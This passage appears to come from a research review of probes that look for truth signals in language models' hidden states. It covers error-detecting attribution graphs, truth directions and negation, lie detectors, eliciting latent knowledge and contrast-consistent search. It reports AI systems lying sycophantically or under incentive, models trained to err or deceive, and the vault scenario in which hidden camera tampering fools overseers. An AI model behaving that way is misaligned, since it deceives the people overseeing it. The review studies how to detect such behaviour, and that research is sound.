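These results show that computations leading to right and wrong outputs often differ in ways a classifier can learn. This does not establish that the circuit tracks truth, because harder steps go wrong more often. The classifier may be detecting difficulty, like a correctness probe that has only learned which questions are easy.

The graphs taken before a step are the best reason to suspect this. On word problems, the classifier predicted errors from these graphs as well as it did from graphs taken after the step, and on arithmetic it already scored 0.86 before the model had written any of the step. The classifier may be detecting that a hard calculation is coming. Or the mistake may already be under way, for instance because the model is about to multiply when it should add. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

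The distribution of the graphs also fits the difficulty account. In Zhao and colleagues' plots for word problems, wrong steps lie inside the range of correct ones, and some correct steps lie in a region with no wrong steps. They call this region a "zone of computational integrity", but easy steps would produce the same pattern.

Zhao and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by testing arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately. The graphs kept their advantage at each level, so the overall length of a problem can't explain the whole result. But steps within a problem also differ in difficulty, since adding 5 and 9 is much easier than multiplying −9 by 54.

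Length could affect the graphs more directly. One measure that separates right from wrong steps is the total number of active features, which probably grows with the amount of text before the step, since every token can activate up to 128 features in each layer. A probe on an averaged hidden state doesn't have this count, which might partly explain why it did worse. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously, although it analyses graphs of the written steps, not of the network. In those graphs, the relative position of a step made up 55% of the importance of all features in correct chains and 23% in incorrect ones. A classifier given only the position and length of each step would show how much of the score they can explain.

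The type of step also matters. The labelling instructions for word problems require introductory phrases and accurate restatements to be marked correct. If 40% of the correct steps were of this kind, a detector that could only distinguish calculations from other text would score 0.70, the same as the graphs. This is probably not the full explanation, because the layer-0 probes should also have been able to detect whether a step contained a calculation, and they scored only 0.56.

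Guo and colleagues took only the model's most probable answer to each question, so their right and wrong answers always belong to different questions. A better test would be to sample several answers to the same question, some right and some wrong, and check whether the graphs can be used to tell them apart.

### Changing the features behind an error

Interventions avoid part of this problem, because changing a feature that merely accompanies hard steps should not correct the answer. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 is 14, it wrongly multiplied 14 by 7 and got 98. The graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication, and when the researchers set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In a second example, the model was evaluating −(5 + 4 × 9) and subtracted 41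 from −1. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gives the correct answer, −41.

He and colleagues report a similar repair to a binary search, a method that repeatedly halves a sorted list. The model had written an update that could make the program loop forever. When one feature was suppressed, the model wrote the correct line.

In these cases the features affect what the model does, but they do not indicate errors. Correcting the answers required weakening the multiplication feature in one problem and strengthening it in the other, and the researchers knew which to do because they knew the right answer. The examples were also selected and reported without a success rate, so they do not show how often such repairs work.

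Guo and colleagues tried an intervention on a whole test set of 667 questions with both relevant and distracting passages. In the early layers, they increased attention within the question by half and halved attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. They had diagnosed the problem on the same questions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The intervention is the same for every question and uses no information about which answers are wrong.

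Setting a feature to zero changes the model's computation directly, as well as some of the measures that the classifiers use, such as the average activation. A successful repair therefore does not show that the model itself uses the information in those measures. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) shows that the features behind a probe's score can be largely separate from those that determine the output. It compares attribution graphs traced back from a probe with graphs traced back from the next token, for four kinds of concept. Removing the features behind the probe's score lowered that score but left most of the generated text unchanged. Removing the features behind the next token changed that token in at least 92% of cases and hardly affected the probe's score.

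## Directions that separate true statements from false ones

Most research on truth signals uses ordinary factual statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", rather than sums. Since 2023, researchers have found directions that separate true statements from false ones with high accuracy. They disagree about whether these directions track truth or something that usually accompanies it, and whether there is one direction or many.

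### Early probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published one of the first such probes in 2023. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true, and recorded the hidden states of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Facebook, as it processed them. Their probe was a small neural network rather than a linear formula. To check that it had not just learned patterns specific to topics such as animals or companies, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and it still did well.

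In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Accuracy on topics left out of training ranged from 69% to 97%. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. It rose only to between 53% and 60% when they added negated statements about companies and the affirmative version of every test statement to the training set.

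Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. A shorter version of their paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, lists candidates such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". The first is the easiest to rule out. The others are harder because experimenters can only label statements whose truth is uncontroversial, and among those, the true statements are also the generally accepted ones.

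### A direction that changes the model's verdict

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used templates to write short, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and which of two numbers is larger. They also made negated versions and joined statements with "and" or "or".

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide where to probe a language model. They gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced the model's hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacements in three groups of hidden states moved the model's answer towards TRUE. One group was at the name of the city, another was just before the answer, and the third was at the last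 word and full stop of the statement. They expected the third group to contain information about the truth of the whole statement.

To get a direction from these hidden states, they subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

Logistic regression, the more common method, finds the direction that best separates the training examples. If another feature interferes with truth, this direction tilts away from that feature, so it may classify well without matching the direction along which truth varies.

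Marks and Tegmark then added θ to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the verdict moved. A score of 0 means no change. A score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse. The test statements were all about Spanish words, which none of the directions below had been trained on. For the 13-billion-weight model, the scores were:

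| Training text | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

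A direction learned from statements about cities changes how the model judges statements about Spanish vocabulary. The two methods for finding a direction classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so classification accuracy is a poor guide to which direction the model uses.

The last two rows are a control that uses nonfactual text ending with either the model's most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. The difference-of-means direction from this text still had a large effect, which Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain. One likely reason is that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so the intervention cannot easily distinguish a truth direction from a plausibility direction. The correlation is −0.89 in the negated Spanish statements, so repeating the intervention on those would have been a better test.

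The classification results are stronger evidence against the explanation that these directions track plausibility. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on statements where the true version is less probable. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words.

### Why negation reverses a probe

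Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions instead of one. They approximated the hidden state at the end of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

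A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements finds the sum t_G + t_P. In negated statements, however, truth varies along t_G − t_P. Apart from a constant factor, the probe's score on a negated statement is therefore

τ · (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ · (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

A probe trained on affirmative statements works on negated ones only if t_G is longer than t_P. If t_P is longer, the score has the wrong sign, and the probe marks true statements as false. If they have the same length, the probe cannot separate true statements from false ones. The probe can therefore fail badly on negation even when the hidden states contain a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements.

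Training on affirmative and negated statements together recovers t_G, the direction that separates true from false statements of both kinds. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier around this direction, and in LLaMA3-8B it was 94% accurate on topics left out of training. Logistic regression trained on the same mixture did equally well, so the training data mattered more than the method. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were in neither classifier's training data, their classifier was 75% accurate and logistic regression was 70% accurate.

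Bürger and colleagues' classifier had a larger advantage over logistic regression on lies that the model itself produced. They used 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, an estate agent has to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about insects. The classifier was right on 95% of the 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

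After Bürger and colleagues removed both the general direction t_G and the direction t_P from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones. The model apparently had additional information that was specific to the topic.

### Changes with layer, task and instruction

Bürger and colleagues examined only layer 12, so their two-dimensional picture describes one stage of the computation. Poulis and colleagues measured the two directions at every layer of a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their results explain the reversal in layers 4 to 10 described earlier. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation associated with truth and the general direction for only about 10%, so the formula above predicts that an affirmative probe will get negated statements backwards. At layer 12, each direction accounted for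 about a third. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling, and affirmative probes worked on negated statements too.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that probes fail on negation because the models are weak, rather than because of the probes themselves. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But they counted any AUROC above chance (0.5) as success. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the polarity direction is still strong, so probes at a slightly later layer might have done better.

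Their control with random weights is more decisive. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, probes for statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. A record of the words was therefore not enough for the probes to learn which statements were true, and the information comes from training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that may account for this. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and separating them from false ones helps a model predict what comes next.

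Probes also transfer poorly from simple statements to more complicated ones. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at layer 25 on claims about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, and it separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city claims. Most of the decline came when the list grew from two cities to three, at which point comparing two facts is no longer enough. Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. True and false equations with one operation were easy to separate, but a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

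Poulis and colleagues interpret the low scores as a limit on truth directions when a model has to keep track of intermediate results, but they did not examine the models' own answers. If a model of this size cannot count the cities reliably, its hidden states contain no reliable truth signal for a probe to find, and the low scores may reflect its poor counting. The harder statements are also longer, which could separately affect the scores.

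Instructions also changed the directions. In one condition, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Probes trained with the instruction also transferred better between tasks. Without it, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements, while one trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly. With the instruction, the scores rose to 1.0 and 0.96. A meaningless prefix of the same length, "Green table running bright", shifted the direction less and did not improve transfer.

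The instructed probes may be detecting the answer that the model is about to give. Marks and Tegmark found that hidden states just before a verdict directly encode the words "true" and "false", and an upcoming "yes" would naturally look much the same whether the question is about a sum or a city. A control by Poulis and colleagues supports this explanation. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions were again very similar to those found without any instruction. If this explanation is right, the better transfer reflects how the model produces its answers more than a common signal for truth in what it reads.

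### Unfamiliar wording

A statement can also be reworded without changing its meaning. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, reordering the words as the *Star Wars* character Yoda would, and translating them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from four families. For each alteration they trained a new probe on the altered statements, so a low score could not be due simply to the probe having been trained on different wording.

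They measured how unfamiliar the wording was by its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token in a statement a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and less expected text has a higher value. For models whose training data are public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that perplexity is high when the phrases in a statement are rare in that data.

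On the original true-or-false statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored at least 0.96. Scores fell as perplexity rose in all four collections of questions. On the one collection where Haller and colleagues checked, scores fell at least as fast for questions the model had answered correctly. With a non-linear probe, scores fell more steeply for the 70-billion-weight Llama model than for the smaller ones. Translation also lowered scores, even though it did not raise perplexity.

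Negation was the exception and hardly affected the scores. Since these probes had been trained on negated statements, this fits the two-direction account, in which the model encodes the information but a probe trained only on affirmative statements uses the wrong direction to read it. The result also counts against Bao and colleagues' view that the model is at fault.

The decline under other changes means that the truth signal often fails the test suggested by the safety condition, because a different wording of the same fact could easily have produced a wrong reading. Some of the decline is unsurprising, since a typing error in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the statement, and a person would do worse too. But when Haller and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was true, its performance fell even faster than the probes' did, so the problem seems to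 affect the model's judgement as a whole and not only the part a probe can read.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two labels must classify every statement as true or false, including statements about things the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested such probes in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, using statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They labelled these statements "neither" and mixed them with true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights, two-label probes frequently classified the "neither" statements as true or false with confidence, even with an added procedure that let the probes abstain.

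A second problem is that probes commonly read only the last token, and the signal may be gone by the end of the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore developed a method that examines every token. It first finds the tokens that best distinguish one class of statement from the rest, using only the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It then trains a probe on those tokens. They built separate probes for true statements, false statements and those that are neither, and combined the scores into three probabilities. This method classified statements better than the two-label probes and transferred better from one subject to another.

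They also tested whether the models use these directions. They shifted the hidden state just before the word that completes a statement, and compared the effect on the correct word with that on a random word of the same length. The direction from their "true" probe had nearly three times the effect of the difference-of-means direction, which had been the most effective in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. Bürger and colleagues' direction had almost as large an effect as the probe's. Which direction seems to influence the model most therefore depends partly on the task, since Marks and Tegmark changed verdicts on finished statements, while this experiment changed how statements end.

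Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models have a third kind of signal, separate from true and false. This conclusion needs some caution, because every statement they label neither true nor false contains made-up names, so the probe might be detecting unfamiliar names. Statements about real but obscure cities, or about unsettled questions, would make a better test.

The directions that probes find for "true" and "false" are not exactly opposite. This does not show that truth and falsehood are not opposites, because the design of the probes could produce the same result by itself. The "true" probe separates true statements from a mixture of false statements and statements that are neither, and the "false" probe separates false statements from a mixture of the other two classes. If the averages for the three classes formed an equilateral triangle, difference-of-means probes would give directions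 120 degrees apart rather than 180, even though true and false statements would sit symmetrically on either side of the third class.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The studies so far mostly concern facts about the world. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of statement, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
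- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

For ethical statements, the label records whether people generally consider the behaviour acceptable. A linear probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the other four.

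The same probes failed almost completely on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To test sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a fictional user had claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user, and as honest if it kept its original answer. Because the original answer can be wrong, even a perfect truth signal might not match these labels.

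The other set began with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this set, because the user had asked for false ones. With the labels reversed, a probe that tracks literal truth should score close to 0, and one that tracks doing what the user expects should score close to 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither closely.

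Yet when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on every one. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of statement fails to find it. What this direction represents is less clear. It gives high scores to true statements in the factual sets and to false ones after the instruction to be dishonest, so it cannot represent literal truth. It is closer to honesty as the experimenters defined it.

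To predict which probes would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared directions by their Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the hidden states vary in each direction. Ordinary cosine similarity leaves out Σ and treats every direction alike. For example, if the hidden states have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary similarity of −0.92, which makes them look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis similarity is 0.995, because the hidden states vary so little along the axis where the probes disagree that it barely affects the probes' scores.

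This measure predicted AUROC on the other set almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). The result is less surprising than it looks, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One of those probes was trained on that kind of statement and is nearly always right about it, so any probe whose scores correlate with its scores must do well too. The measure is good for comparing probes, but it does not explain why a model represents two kinds of truth similarly.

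Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-weight Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest that this separation between sycophantic lying and the other types of statement may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The same training could equally have caused the two changes independently.

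### One direction, many, or a spectrum

Bürger and colleagues' leftover signal for cities is evidence against a single truth direction, since removing such a direction should leave nothing for a probe to find. Ying and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by training a probe on all their sets, removing its direction from the hidden states, training another on what was left, and repeating the process. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each worked on every set. After removing these and others shared by several sets, they still found directions that worked well for one set and were close to chance on the rest.

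The opposite view is that models have only local directions, one for each kind of statement. A probe trained on every kind could then succeed by adding the local directions together, so its success is weak evidence of a common direction. Transfer to kinds of statement absent from the training data is much harder to explain this way. Another experiment by Ying and colleagues also fits badly with this view. They erased all the linear information about one kind of truth and retrained probes on the others. Each new probe still worked on the kind it was trained on. On other kinds, some probes transferred as before and others failed completely, which means that different kinds of truth share some directions but not all.

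Ying and colleagues propose a spectrum, with general, partly shared and local directions in the same hidden states. This fits the evidence best, but partly because it rules out so little. A single clear counterexample would have refuted the view that the directions are all general or the view that they are all local, whereas a spectrum fits almost any mixture of successful and failed transfer.

The spectrum also doesn't show which directions the model uses. Ying and colleagues shifted the hidden states of an eight-billion-weight Llama model along different directions as it answered factual questions, and measured the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Most of the local directions raised this ratio, by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test favours local directions learned from facts, since the general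 one also had to cover sycophancy. Even so, the best direction for monitoring many kinds of statement can have little to do with how the model gets its facts right.

Later work on lying has found similar gaps. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. When a prompt had induced the lie, detectors worked better on more capable models, so results from small models may understate how well detectors can work. But detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models that had been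 trained to say the opposite of what they believed.

These results don't settle whether the general direction tracks truth or common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements cannot distinguish being true from being "commonly believed". The easy transfer between fact and fiction in Ying and colleagues' results makes this worry more serious. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" describes an event that never happened, but it agrees with what people have written, as does "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". One could reply that the Frodo sentence is true within its story, and that the model takes the story as the implied context.

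Popular misconceptions are a better test, because the accepted answer is false. Haller and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.75 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions, before any rewording. But the probes were trained on the same questions and could have learned patterns specific to them. A stronger test would take a direction learned only from uncontroversial facts and apply it, without further training, to misconceptions that the model can correct when asked.

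## Searching for truth without labelled examples

Researchers can use a popular misconception as a test only after someone has corrected it. If everyone still believes a falsehood, the experimenter will label it true. A probe trained on such labels might learn what people would judge true rather than what is true, and its scores would not reveal the difference. This matters most for questions that people cannot answer, where a truth signal inside a capable model would also be most useful.

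### Translating the model or simulating the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem by imagining an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, although nothing in the video reveals it.

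One remedy is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this training could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator translates what the predictor's states imply about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator uses the states only to infer what the video will show, then gives the answer a person watching it would give.

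If people judge every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and fit the data equally well. They differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the answer matters. If people make predictable mistakes in the training cases, the simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes. Researchers call the task of getting the translator's answers "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

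### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the logical fact that exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true. They expected few other features of a model to have this property, so searching for it might find truth.

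The search starts with yes-or-no questions that aren't labelled with their answers. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the experimenter writes a contrast pair, which consists of one text ending in "Yes" (x+) and one ending in "No" (x−). One of them must be right, but the experimenter doesn't need to know which. The model processes both texts, and the experimenter saves the hidden state at the last token of each.

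The most obvious difference between the two hidden states comes from the final word, "Yes" or "No". A probe that detected only this word could give every x+ a probability of 1 and every x− a probability of 0, which would be consistent but useless for finding truth. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from each "No" state. The two groups then have the same average, so the final word no longer splits them into separate clusters.

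A linear probe then converts each normalised state into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so it penalises a probe that stays undecided. Some worked values are:

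| Probe's output | p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "Yes" | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 |
| Confident "No" | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either term alone would allow a degenerate solution, because a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 satisfies the first term perfectly, and one that gives every statement a probability of 0 satisfies the second.

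The top two rows have the same loss, although only one of them can be right about cats. The loss therefore cannot be used to distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues evaluated each probe by counting whichever reading was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%. The loss also favours extreme values. Levinstein and Herrmann note in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is. The outputs therefore do not measure the model's confidence.

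Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten collections of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. Excluding one model that had been trained on nine of the ten collections, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only one of the six with the same basic design as today's chat models, the method scored 61.7%.

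Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The model's hidden states seem to have still contained right answers when it gave wrong ones. But correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the model copying the errors.

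### Other features that satisfy the loss

The loss does not refer to truth, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimise it by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k. Such a probe could output p(x+) = 1 and p(x−) = 0 for questions that contain a k, and the reverse for all others. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, although the outputs depend only on whether the question contains a k. The paper also proves that any probe can be converted into one for an arbitrary feature without changing a symmetrical version of the loss.

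The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to pick out the letter k from the hidden states, and even if one can, training might not find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds in practice, using Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and a collection of film reviews that the method had classified well as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes separated Banana from Shed perfectly, but others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not.

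A probe that detected only "Banana" could not satisfy the loss. The word appears in both halves of a pair, so the probe would give both a probability of 1 and have a loss of 2. The successful probes must have used a combination, such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed", which is true of exactly one half of each pair. This combination was evidently present in Chinchilla's hidden states and stood out more than the reviewer's opinion.

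A more realistic version added a fictional expert's opinion, again chosen at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

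Another experiment avoided this ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and always misclassifying those about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. Simpler methods that also use no labels mostly gave the right answer. This experiment comes closest to the human simulator, though Alice is a character in the prompt rather than the person who supplied the labels.

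Even without distractions, the consistency requirement does not seem to add much accuracy. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which data vary most and does not test for consistency. When Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two halves of each pair, it was 70.1% accurate, about one percentage point below their own method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tend to agree on individual questions. Most of the accuracy probably comes from using contrast pairs, which cancels out nearly everything the two texts have in common.

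Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments show that a probe with a low loss can still be inaccurate, even when nobody has added a distraction. They used simple statements and their negations as contrast pairs in LLaMA 30b. Their linear probes had losses between 0.002 and 0.004, lower than for the confident pairs in the table, but were only 53% to 56% accurate. Some non-linear probes had learned which sentence contained the negation, despite the normalisation.

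Farquhar and colleagues doubt one reply to these objections, which is that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Adding consistency conditions would not necessarily help either. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1.

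Another response, proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is to group similar contrast pairs and normalise each group separately, which should remove a feature like Banana. But distracting features also occur in text that nobody has altered. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B political statements and asked whether each was factually correct. Most methods separated the statements by political leaning instead. These included a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, so a few easy labels did not solve the problem.

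Canavan and colleagues also tested unbalanced training data, such as sequences of computer commands, 99% of them harmless. They also tested data that mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. No method was reliable under any of these conditions. Combining several probes, or combining labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones, helped only partly.

### Models trained to err when a name appears

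In all these experiments, when a probe fails to find the right answer, it is hard to know whether the model had it internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to make known mistakes. If the prompt contained the name Alice, training rewarded the correct answer. If it contained Bob, training rewarded a specific kind of error. For example, when a prompt about sums contains Bob, the model accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 37 + 15 = 52 and accepts 37 + 15 = 62. They made 96 such models by training each of eight open models, with up to 12 billion weights, on each of twelve sets of questions.

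They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn either. On Bob's, they come apart. To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between following Bob and following the truth each one closed:

gap recovered = (AUROC of probe − AUROC of floor) / (AUROC of ceiling − AUROC of floor)

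The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a probe trained with labels on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

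These results are good evidence that the models' hidden states carried the right answer while their outputs followed a different rule. Probes in middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but some in later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe worked nearly as well as at the best layer. This method requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

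Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test, but this dropped to 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This is a serious weakness, because the main reason to do without labels is to train on questions that people cannot answer. The method had one advantage over labelled probes: when it worked well on Alice's questions, it rarely followed Bob's errors.

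Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the usual pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did less well on question sets where the models had not learned Bob's errors properly, which suggests that it detected something about how the models were answering and was not reacting to the name alone.

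The design has two limits. First, the models learned correct answers for Alice in the same training that taught them Bob's errors, which may have made the truth signal unusually clear. Second, the experiment separates truth from the model's output but not from what a competent person would conclude, because people could supply the correct labels, so it cannot distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of a well-informed judge. Distinguishing the two would require questions that the people who label the training data reliably get wrong but the experimenter does not.

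### An impossibility theorem about training on behaviour

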